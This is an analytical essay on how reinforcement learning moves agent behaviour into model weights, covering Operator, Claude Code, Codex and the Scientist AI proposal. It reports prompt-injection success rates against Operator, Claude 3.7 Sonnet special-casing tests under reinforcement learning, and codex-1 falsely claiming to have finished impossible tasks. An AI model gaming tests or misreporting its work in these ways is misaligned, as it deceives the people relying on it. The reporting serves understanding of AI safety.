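If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, so programs commonly add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The same happens if all four succeed. The group then teaches the model nothing, however long the attempts took. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed results is

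1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model completes a task half the time, a group of four attempts contains both successes and failures 88% of the time. If it completes the task 2% of the time, that drops to 8%, and even a group of 32 attempts contains both less than half the time.

Developers therefore look for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. *Neos* (2026), which trains a model to combine search with reasoning about images, tries up to twice as many questions as an update needs and keeps only the questions with mixed results. The formula also shows why this training has to come after pretraining. A model that never succeeds gets no useful signal from outcome rewards, and pretraining makes the first successes likely enough to learn from.

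The attempts take most of the time. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) allow each attempt up to 300 turns or one hour, and reward it only on whether the tests pass. *PEARL* (2026) reports a SWE-bench experiment in which generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though this stage had four times as many processors as the weight updates.

### From o1 to K2-Horizon

Developers first used outcome rewards on a large scale for reasoning, where an attempt is a single long answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after training it by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1, given one try per problem, solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the training tasks or the reward.

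DeepSeek published much more about R1 in January 2025. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it trained a base model on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format. The model had no tools and no environment apart from the checker. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Both scores come from one model before and after training, so they isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better than OpenAI's comparison of two products. Sang and colleagues take R1 as evidence that outcome rewards were enough to train reasoning and planning, with much less human supervision of each step.

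OpenAI extended the approach to tools with o3, which it released in April 2025. According to Sang and colleagues, o3 learned when and how to call a range of tools as part of its reasoning. OpenAI published scores for the finished model but not the environments or rewards, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training with tools contributed.

In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed more about how it trained Kimi K2. It generated many tool-use trajectories, fine-tuned the model on them and then applied reinforcement learning. Programs checked the results where possible, and the model graded responses to other tasks against written criteria. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in single attempts. That figure reflects all of the model's training, including pretraining.

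In 2026 several open developers described agent tasks as a separate part of training. GLM-5's developers trained it first on reasoning problems, then agent tasks, then general conversation. It scored about 20% higher on average than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on eight benchmarks, but the developers had also changed its architecture and earlier training. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on coding tasks in working software projects, tool use in more than 150 simulated service domains, and search tasks with a reward that depends mainly on the final answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each field, including agent tasks, and then training a single model to match the experts' probabilities on its own responses.

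The best-documented open recipe of the year is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Despite its name, it is unrelated to Kimi K2. The university released six models, the pretraining data, the code and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The team made five copies of the largest model, which has about 375 billion weights, and trained each by reinforcement learning in a different field: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. The copies acted in environments such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the results. The team then merged the copies' weights into one model, which took a few minutes and kept most of each copy's gains. In tests, the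 merged model had trouble with unfamiliar scaffold formats, among other gaps, so the team fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

The finished model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a benchmark of tool use, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four open models released around the same time. That score reflects the whole recipe, not reinforcement learning alone. The model did less well on expert-level science questions.

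Imitation is still a large part of these recipes. *K2-Horizon* reports about 4.7 days of reinforcement learning for the largest model, with the five copies training in parallel, compared with 8.6 days of fine-tuning. Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens accounted for most of the computation, so Boaz Barak's picture of a thin layer over a large predictor still describes where the computation goes. But in *K2-Horizon* the developer has put much of that layer into the weights, where a customer who only writes a scaffold can't replace it.

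### What training moves into the weights

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, compared base models with finished versions of the same models on SWE-bench Verified. Post-training is everything that developers do after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5:

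| Share of attempts or cases | Qwen, base | Qwen, post-trained | MiMo, base | MiMo, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Ran tests | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |

The base models already did much of an agent's work, editing files and running tests in most attempts, but they often failed to react to a bad result or to finish. Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the base models needed a modified scaffold, while the finished models used the original one. Base-model runs also ended after at most 30 steps, which may have prevented some submissions. The table therefore shows where post-training probably helps, but not how much of the gain comes from rewards.

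A reward can teach a model when to call a tool. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method called ARTIST, in which the model mixes reasoning with tool calls and gets a reward only for the outcome. Nobody labels where it should have used a calculator. If the model gets the right answer more often when it runs a calculation than when it guesses, the attempts with calculations have positive advantages on average, and the model becomes more likely to call the calculator in similar situations.

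The same comparison can teach a model to recover from errors, since an attempt in which it repairs a mistake may earn the reward and one in which it ignores the mistake won't. Developers also teach recovery through fine-tuning. GLM-5's developers kept mistakes in the demonstrations but excluded them from the update, as they did with tool outputs. The model sees a wrong command and its error message but learns to produce only the correction. It thus gets practice in the situation where SWE-agent often got stuck in 2024.

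Decisions about what to remember have also begun to move from the scaffold into the model. The scaffolds of 2024 shortened the history according to fixed rules. Sang and colleagues describe MemAct, which gives the model a tool for editing the history and trains it on whether the task succeeds, so that it learns what to keep. The invoice agent, for example, might keep the order number and drop the other 40 messages the search found. The scaffold still has to store the history and carry out the edit.

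Knowing when to stop includes both submitting finished work and giving up on a hopeless task. The large increases in explicit submissions in Qin and colleagues' table suggest that post-training makes models better at submitting finished work. *K2-Horizon*'s training in abstention is partly meant to teach models when to give up. But training on long tasks can also make stopping harder. The K2-Horizon team found that this training made their small models prone to repetitive loops, so they added a stage of training on examples of the models' own loops.

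Some parts of an agent stay outside the weights no matter how much training the model gets. A model may learn to ask the owner before sending an email, but only the scaffold can block the email until she approves it. The mailbox password also belongs in the scaffold, since each customer has a different one and needs to be able to change it. The scaffold should also log the tool calls it runs, because the model's account of what it did could be wrong.

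These parts leave the customer with real control over what the agent can reach, which supports part of the responsibility premise. They give the customer less control over what the agent tries to do with its access, which depends partly on which attempts the developer rewarded. A badly designed check can reward attempts that exploit it without doing the job.

### Agent trajectories in late pretraining

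Developers now add agent trajectories before pretraining ends, so a company that skipped reinforcement learning and sold the base model as a goal-free predictor might still be selling a model trained on agent behavior. They add the trajectories in a late phase that many call mid-training, when the model still learns to predict the next token but from more carefully chosen text. Developers also lengthen the context window in this phase, and long trajectories suit that purpose.

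The K2-Horizon team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase and included agent trajectories from the start. GLM-5's developers increased the share of software-generated trajectories in the later stages of mid-training. They also added about 160 billion tokens of text pairing reported software problems with programmers' proposed changes. Neither team's training objective includes a reward, but the text shows the model what an agent does next.

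Qin and colleagues tested copies of their own 30-billion-weight model saved at different points in pretraining, using the SWE-agent scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 10.15% of the problems just before its training data first included trajectories, and 27.30% at the end of the next stage, which included them. Two further stages raised the score only to 30.65%.

Before training on the trajectories, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a change that the scaffold could apply to the code. Afterwards, 64% did. The model also ran tests more often and got stuck in loops less. However, the same stage raised the length of the training texts from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, which could also have helped, because an agent's history on these problems can be very long. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the trajectories from that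 of the longer texts. The result still matters for the usefulness premise, because the earlier copy was closer to a goal-free predictor and was much worse at the task.

It is harder to say whether the later copy still counts as goal-free. It might meet the literal definition, since nobody had rewarded it for an outcome. But the trajectories may come from models that developers did reward, and developers may have selected the successful trajectories. GLM-5's developers, for example, used both reinforcement learning and a selection check to produce demonstrations for fine-tuning.

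Filtering training data for success can partly substitute for a reward. Suppose an agent trying to get an invoice paid starts by searching the mailbox in 20% of its attempts and by sending a reminder in the other 80%. Searching leads to payment 60% of the time, and a reminder 10% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 12 succeed after a search and 8 after a reminder. If the developer keeps only the successes, 60% of them begin with a search. A model trained only to predict these records will, if it learns to do so accurately, give the search a probability of 60%, up from the original agent's 20%, and so shift toward the action that more often got the invoice paid.

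This doesn't make the base model an agent in ordinary use. Qin and colleagues had to begin each run with the first three steps of another model's trajectory, and their scaffold gave a hint when a base model repeated itself or tried to submit without changing anything. A model can also predict what an agent would do without sharing the agent's preferences, as it can continue a thief's confession. But a customer's scaffold will supply exactly the kind of history that elicits the agent's behaviour, which is a problem for the safety premise. The customer would then be relying on behaviour shaped by someone else's rewards, and might not know what those rewards were.

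A buyer could ask for an earlier checkpoint of *K2-Horizon*, because the team released checkpoints from every stage, including those from before mid-training. Even these were trained on some material about pursuing goals. The largest of the five pretraining datasets, at 8.37 of roughly 21.6 terabytes, contains reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text, and a smaller one contains examples of following instructions. A company that wanted a cleaner predictor would have to remove such material and repeat the pretraining. It would probably also need a new way to teach the model how software and people respond to an agent's actions, because many of the records that show this would have been removed.

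## Operator, Claude Code and Codex, 2025 to 2026

The developers of GLM-5 and K2-Horizon published long accounts of how they trained their models to act. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the best-known agents, disclose much less. They rarely say whether they trained a model inside the scaffold they sell it with. This matters to outside builders because a model trained that way has practised with one program's tools, instructions and method of shortening the history. A customer who writes a different scaffold loses some of the benefit of that practice, and one who copies the scaffold but uses another model loses all of it.

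### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. A user gave it a web task, such as ordering groceries, and Operator carried it out in its own browser. It ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which OpenAI built on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model works in a loop. Each pass adds a screenshot to its context, and the model reasons in text about the next step, then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop continues until the model decides that the task is finished or that it needs the user. Because CUA used the same on-screen interface as a person, it needed no special connection to a website, and the printing firm could have tried it on an online ledger without hiring a programmer.

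According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning, partly on demonstrations by human trainers, taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events, abilities that builders had found hard to supply from outside the model. OpenAI did not publish the tasks, the rewards or the amount of training. The model must have practised with screenshots and mouse actions like those in the product, but whether it practised inside Operator's own scaffold can only be inferred.

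OpenAI reported results on three benchmarks. OSWorld tests control of a whole operating system, WebArena uses offline copies of shops, forums and similar sites, and WebVoyager uses live websites.

| Benchmark | CUA | Best earlier agent using screen, mouse and keyboard | Best earlier agent built for web browsing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
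| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

CUA scored far higher than earlier agents that worked through a screen, but only matched those built specifically for the web. The agents differ in model, training and scaffold, so comparing their scores can't show which of these mattered. The scores are nearly two years old and only of historical interest.

Even after reinforcement learning, the user's wording made a large difference to how often a model succeeded. OpenAI asked CUA to find a London concert hall on a booking site. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 when it didn't. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, the model had to load a packaged program and start a server. More detailed instructions raised its success rate from 0% to 90%, again over ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough rate, but a change that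 large is unlikely to be luck.

OpenAI put some of Operator's safeguards into the weights and others into the product. It trained the model to get the user's confirmation before sending an email or placing an order, and to refuse banking transactions. The product blocked certain websites, and a second model monitored the screen and could pause the agent. On email sites, a "watch mode" stopped the agent whenever the user looked at another page.

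A model trained to ask for confirmation sometimes fails to do so. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. After training, in a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. At that rate, if the printing firm sent 50 emails through Operator, about four would go out without approval, while the firm's own scaffold would hold all 50.

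Training did more than prompting against prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in an email is written to look like an instruction to the agent. OpenAI tested the defences on 31 attack scenarios that had worked against older versions of the model. The attacks worked 62% of the time with no protection, 47% with only a warning in the prompt and 23% with the final model. A customer who could write prompts but not train the weights would have had to rely on the weaker defence, the warning, or on restrictions outside the model.

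On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o version of Operator with one based on o3, its reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the new version had "minimal additional training" beyond o3, including data on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. This suggests that a general model could already do most of what Operator needed, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI did not quantify "minimal" or disclose how much computer use o3's own training included. The API version stayed on GPT-4o, so customers who built their own browsing agents had an older model than OpenAI's product used.

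In July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode" and announced that the Operator site would close, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Agent mode is now gone too, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that OpenAI released on 9 July 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*).

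### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made it generally available in May. It runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. When a programmer asks it to fix a failing test, for example, the model reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer.

Claude Code's designers wanted a thin scaffold. Anthropic told early users that the program gave them close to raw access to the model and did not force them into a particular way of working. Even so, according to Boris Cherny, the engineer who created it, the first versions used a search index to find code for the model. A program cut the project's code into pieces, stored a numerical summary of each piece and fetched those most similar to the request. The team removed the index after finding that the model usually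 did better by running ordinary text searches itself. An index also goes out of date whenever the code changes, and it creates a second copy to keep secure.

The to-do list went through a similar change. Thariq Shihipar, another engineer on the team, wrote in 2026 that the early models lost track of long jobs, so the team gave Claude a to-do list tool and had the scaffold insert a reminder every five turns. Later models did not need the reminders, which led them to keep following the list when they should have changed it. The team replaced the tool with one that several copies of the model can use to coordinate their work.

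Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish long jobs as its context window filled up. They wrote a scaffold that cleared the context and restarted the model from notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in this way, so they removed the restarts.

These are engineers' accounts of their own work, mostly without published measurements. The engineers consistently say they removed each part because it made up for a weakness that newer models no longer had, so it had become useless or harmful. A customer building around a goal-free predictor would probably have to put many of these parts back, because nobody would have trained the predictor to search a project or keep track of a job.

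The program is thin in that it makes few decisions about the work, but it is large. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, and readers counted about 512,000 lines. The program still defines the tools and runs the commands. It also reads a project's standing instructions from a file, summarises the history when the context fills up, and starts subagents, which are copies of the model that each handle part of a job in a separate context.

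The program also enforces permissions. By default, it asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely. In March 2026 the company added a mode in which a second model screens the actions and the user sees far fewer requests. Users in this arrangement have largely stopped reviewing actions the way Karnofsky's driver reads a route before deciding whether to take it, much as Tallinn and Gwern predicted.

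Besides the training on its published tool formats, Anthropic has disclosed one relevant fact about how it trained Claude. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, it reported that the model sometimes wrote code that handled only the specific cases in a test, and attributed this to reinforcement learning. The training therefore included coding tasks in which such code could earn a reward.

Neither disclosure shows that Anthropic trained the model inside the complete Claude Code program, with its instructions, permissions and summaries. Anthropic has an incentive to do so, and the overlap in tools makes it plausible. Outside builders can use the same Claude models through the API and the same published formats, but they cannot tell how much a model's training favours Anthropic's scaffold over theirs.

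### Codex

OpenAI released the scaffold before the specialised model. In April 2025 it published Codex CLI, an open-source terminal program similar to Claude Code. On 16 May it added a Codex agent that ran on OpenAI's computers and used a new specialised model, codex-1.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1 as a version of o3 trained further by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments". The training aimed to make the model write code in a style that human programmers would accept, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they passed.

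For each task, the scaffold created a container, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's computers, and copied the user's code into it. The scaffold allowed internet access while installing the software the project needed, then cut the connection before the model started work. When the model finished, the user received a list of the changes and a log of the commands, and decided whether to accept the work. A mistake by the model could damage the copy in the container but not the files on the user's own computer.

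Some of the training clearly served the product. OpenAI taught codex-1 to cite the files it had changed and the commands it had run, and Codex turned the citations into links for the user. In early tests, the model often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. To correct this, OpenAI altered training environments so that, for example, a file the task required was missing. It penalised the model for reporting results that did not match its actions, and rewarded it for admitting what it could not do. On artificial test cases, the model correctly reported that it could not complete the task 85% of the time, up from 15%.

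These details suggest that codex-1 was probably trained in something close to the Codex scaffold, but OpenAI does not say so directly, and "a variety of environments" could include many scaffolds. The extra training did little for raw ability, since codex-1 scored about the same as o3 on SWE-bench. It mainly affected style, honesty about failure and fit with the product.

OpenAI was more explicit about its next specialised model, GPT-5-Codex, which it introduced in September 2025 as a version of GPT-5 further optimised for agentic coding in Codex. This description is the clearest published sign that OpenAI adapted a model to its own product, but it does not establish which parts of the scaffold were present during training. Customers could use the model in Codex first and through the API about a week later.

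GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November 2025. OpenAI described it as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. SWE-agent had shortened its history by a fixed rule, whereas a model trained to continue after compaction can learn what to keep, as with MemAct. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

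The scaffold still has a role in compaction. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set length, Codex sends it to a special OpenAI service, which returns a shorter version. This version includes an encrypted item that the model can use but the customer can't read. The customer therefore can't know exactly what the agent has remembered, even though they can inspect and rewrite every line of the open-source scaffold.

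OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and a month later built its coding abilities into GPT-5.4, a general model. The models in Codex have since come from the general line. In November, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI launched two GPT-6.2 models for Codex and ChatGPT Work and also began offering one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT. The GPT-5.6 models are due to leave Codex on 23 December. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.3-Codex from the API on 1 April 2027, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists general GPT-6 models as replacements for it and two other models.

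This end to specialisation affects anyone who wants to buy a predictor. In 2025 a customer could choose a general model over the version of it trained for Codex. Now the general model itself runs the agent. A customer who wants only answers can leave out the tools, but the weights will still come from a developer that trains for agent work.

The products have also spread beyond programming. ChatGPT Work, which combines the chatbot with Codex, produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and can run for hours. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Just Turned ChatGPT Into Your New Coworker* reports that, by OpenAI's own count at the launch, more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for work other than coding. It also cites Reuters' description of ChatGPT Work as a response to Claude Cowork, an agent Anthropic had launched in January. Chasing late invoices is the kind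 of job these products are meant for, so the printing firm could now subscribe to one and have no scaffold of its own.

### Kits and hosted scaffolds

Customers who want to build their own agents can get much of the scaffold from the same companies. In March 2025 OpenAI released the Agents SDK, a free software kit with a loop for calling tools and passing work between agents. It also opened a version of CUA to some API customers. Anthropic turned the program behind Claude Code into a kit, and in September 2025 renamed the kit the Claude Agent SDK because customers were using it for much more than code. With either kit, the customer's program still runs the loop and can change it.

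A hosted scaffold shifts more of the work from the customer to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic began offering Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs the loop, stores the history and provides the sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. The customer supplies instructions and tools. The printing firm, for example, would write the house rules and connect the ledger, while Anthropic's software controlled when to shorten the history and how to restart after a crash. The firm would still set the task, but it would have built less of the agent, which weakens the responsibility premise.

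Customers who build on a hosted scaffold also risk the seller discontinuing it. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling agents, and TecAdmin reports that OpenAI plans to retire it on 30 November 2026. OpenAI is also retiring models, and the original GPT-5 and o3 are due to leave the API on 11 December 2026. A builder who has tuned prompts and tools to one of these models has to retest them on its successor, while OpenAI can adjust Codex to a new model before releasing the model.

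### Disputes over access

Customers can avoid hosted scaffolds, but they still need the model, which developers have sometimes withheld. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding-tool company, had to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, a different company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

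Price is a second limit on outside scaffolds. Anthropic sells Claude Code through monthly subscriptions, which can be much cheaper for heavy users than paying for each token through the API. Some outside scaffolds had let users log in with these subscriptions by sending requests that appeared to come from Claude Code, and Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Developers could still build scaffolds that used the API at its normal price, but running the same model in one of them could cost more than running it in Claude Code.

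The largest dispute involved Cursor, a code editor that has its own agent scaffold and lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed to cut access on 12 November and to supply no new models before then.

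OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI added that its growing capabilities brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model. This last reason is hard to reconcile with the responsibility premise, since OpenAI was claiming some responsibility for what happened inside another company's scaffold.

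Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, but the figure suggests Cursor could have survived it. Cursor also offered Anthropic's Claude and its own models.

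Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models for chat and agent requests in Cursor after the cutoff by entering a personal API key and paying OpenAI directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that a personal key would not work for autocomplete, cloud agents, automations or Cursor's command-line program. OpenAI's other recommended option was to install its Codex extension in the editor, which would keep Cursor's windows and menus but replace its agent with OpenAI's.

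*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), published by the research firm IDC in early September, argued that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon and pushed the market towards tighter links between models and scaffolds. OpenAI did not give competition as a reason, but it was selling Codex to the same programmers.

The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. SpaceX dropped the Cursor name on 30 November and relaunched the editor as Grok Build. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement also strengthens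 protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams.

Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and the new protections are also unclear. Restrictions on outputs may be meant to stop SpaceX from training its Grok models on them, but this is a guess. Clubic repeats speculation about why OpenAI changed its mind, including its need for revenue before a stock market listing, and notes that nothing confirms it.

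A company that sold only predictors would have no Codex to protect, so it would have one fewer possible motive for cutting off a customer. OpenAI's stated reasons would still apply, because the company could also distrust a buyer or worry about how the buyer used its model. SpaceX was large enough to negotiate a new contract, but the printing firm would have to accept the standard terms.

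## The Scientist AI proposal and agents built on it, 2025 to 2026

A company that wanted to sell only goal-free predictors would first have to build one, because developers train the models behind Codex and Claude Code to act, and recent base models have often learned from agents' trajectories. The most complete design for such a predictor is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asked whether it was still wise to imitate human intelligence, with its biases and potential for deception, as machines approach human ability.

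### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose the printing firm doesn't know why its customer hasn't paid. The world model might propose that something is wrong with the invoice, that the customer is short of cash, or that the customer disputes the work. Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects, and gets a weight by Bayes' rule:

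P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

T is a theory, D is the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data. P(T), the prior, is the theory's weight before considering the data. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues rely on this penalty partly for safety. A theory that includes a hidden agent with its own plans needs extra bits to describe the agent, so it is less probable than a simpler theory unless it predicts the data much better.

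The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns P(Y | X), the probability that Y is true given X. Ideally it averages over all the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(T | X, D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose the theory of a faulty invoice has a weight of 0.6, the cash shortage 0.3 and the dispute 0.1. If the firm sends a corrected invoice, the customer pays by the end of the month with probability 0.9 under the first theory, 0.5 under the second and 0.2 under the third. The weighted average is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02, or 0.71. A system that used only the most likely theory would return 0.9. Averaging matters most when a less likely theory implies serious harm, because a system that dropped that theory would miss the danger.

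Scientist AI outputs the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and divides them among all the ways of wording the same claim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of inputting the statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030 and getting an output of 0.05.

The inference machine stores nothing between questions, so the same question gets the same answer regardless of what came before, and any information it needs about the printing firm's case has to be in X. This restriction is meant to keep it from becoming an agent, which would need somewhere to store its goal and its place in a plan.

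Each question also has a single correct answer. A chat model can reply to the firm's owner in thousands of acceptable ways, and training could favour replies with a further effect, such as bringing her back tomorrow. For the corrected invoice, the inference machine has to return 0.71. An output of 0.80 might persuade the owner to send the invoice, but training would count it as an error of 0.09 whatever the invoice achieved. An ideal system therefore cannot steer events through its choice of answer.

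This reasoning fails if X is impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, that is zero divided by zero, so any output fits. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises. The reasoning also fails when a prediction can make itself true. A forecast that a bank will collapse might start a run on the bank, while a reassuring forecast might prevent one, so either could prove correct. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence.

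A real system would only approximate this. The sum over theories is too long to compute, so a neural network has to learn to estimate it, mostly from examples that the world model generates. To find the theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNets, a way of training a network to produce candidates with probability proportional to a score (here the prior times the fit to the data) instead of only the best one. The network might still miss a good theory that is unlike any it has tried. Including the theories that scientists have already proposed would help with this. The network might also get a theory roughly right but its details wrong, and error margins on the output would help with that.

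Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power brings the network closer to the correct answer. But when they wrote, researchers had tested these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

### The customer's loop

Users could turn Scientist AI into an agent by querying it repeatedly. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues would have a copy of it estimate the probability that each question or answer would lead to harm, and withhold the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. The copy must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

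Such screening targets harmful uses, so it would not block most agents. It would allow the printing firm's question about its invoice and the questions that followed.

A program that acts on such answers can be very short. At each step it chooses

a* = argmax over a of P(G | h, a)

where G is the goal, written as a statement that will turn out true or false, h is the history of what the program has done and observed, and a is a candidate action. This is Holden Karnofsky's tool with the last line changed from displaying the result to executing it. For the printing firm, G is that the customer pays by the end of the month, and the predictor might return these values:

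| Candidate action | Probability of payment by the end of the month |
|---|---|
| Send another reminder | 0.55 |
| Have the owner telephone | 0.62 |
| Send a corrected invoice | 0.71 |

The program sends the corrected invoice, adds the result to the history and queries the predictor again. The predictor's probabilities must reflect what each action would cause, rather than what usually accompanied it in past records. Scientist AI's theories are causal so that it can estimate these effects.

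If the program considers 8 candidate actions at each of 50 steps, it makes 400 queries. An agent whose model writes the next action directly needs about 50. The program can send all eight queries for a step at once, so the job need not take eight times as long, but the firm still pays for 400 answers. To check for harm, the program compares each of the eight actions with doing nothing, which takes nine more queries per step, or 450 over the job, for a total of 850. A bare probability may take less computing to produce than a page of reasoning, but Scientist AI would also generate explanations before answering hard questions, which takes more.

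The agent also needs something to propose the eight candidates. Bengio and colleagues face the same problem with scientific experiments, which are too numerous to list. They would train a separate generator to propose an experiment more often the more it should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. A developer could do the same for debt collection by training a generator to favour actions with a high predicted probability of payment. The training signal would come from predictions instead of real payments, but it would still push the weights toward actions that achieve a goal. The agent would then contain both a goal-free predictor and a model trained to act.

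Leaving the generator untrained is safer in this respect but limits the agent. Suppose each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of being the action that a difficult step requires. Eight independent proposals then include that action 57% of the time. In a job with five such steps, the proposals include the right action at all five only about 6% of the time, however accurate the predictor is.

The other difficulty is that P(G | h, a) depends on what the program will do after a. Searching the mailbox doesn't by itself make anybody pay. If the query assumes the firm does nothing afterwards, the search might score 0.40, the same as doing nothing, and the program will never search. If the query assumes the program will act on what it finds, the search might score 0.80 and beat all three options in the table.

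The query therefore has to describe the rest of the plan. It could specify that a competent clerk takes over, but this would overrate actions that a clerk could follow up and the program couldn't. Or it could specify that the same program carries on, but then the predictor has to forecast a program whose choices depend on the predictor's own later answers. Suppose the program abandons any case with a probability of payment below 0.3. If the predictor answers 0.1, the program gives up, and the customer then pays with probability 0.1. If it answers 0.7, the program continues, and the customer pays with probability 0.7. Both answers are correct, and the one the predictor returns determines what happens. The argument that relies on a single correct answer therefore fails here. Asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence doesn't help, because the program exists to act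 on the answer.

The loop keeps the goal in code that the owner can read, change or delete without altering the predictor. She can log the scores of the rejected actions to see why the program selected the corrected invoice.

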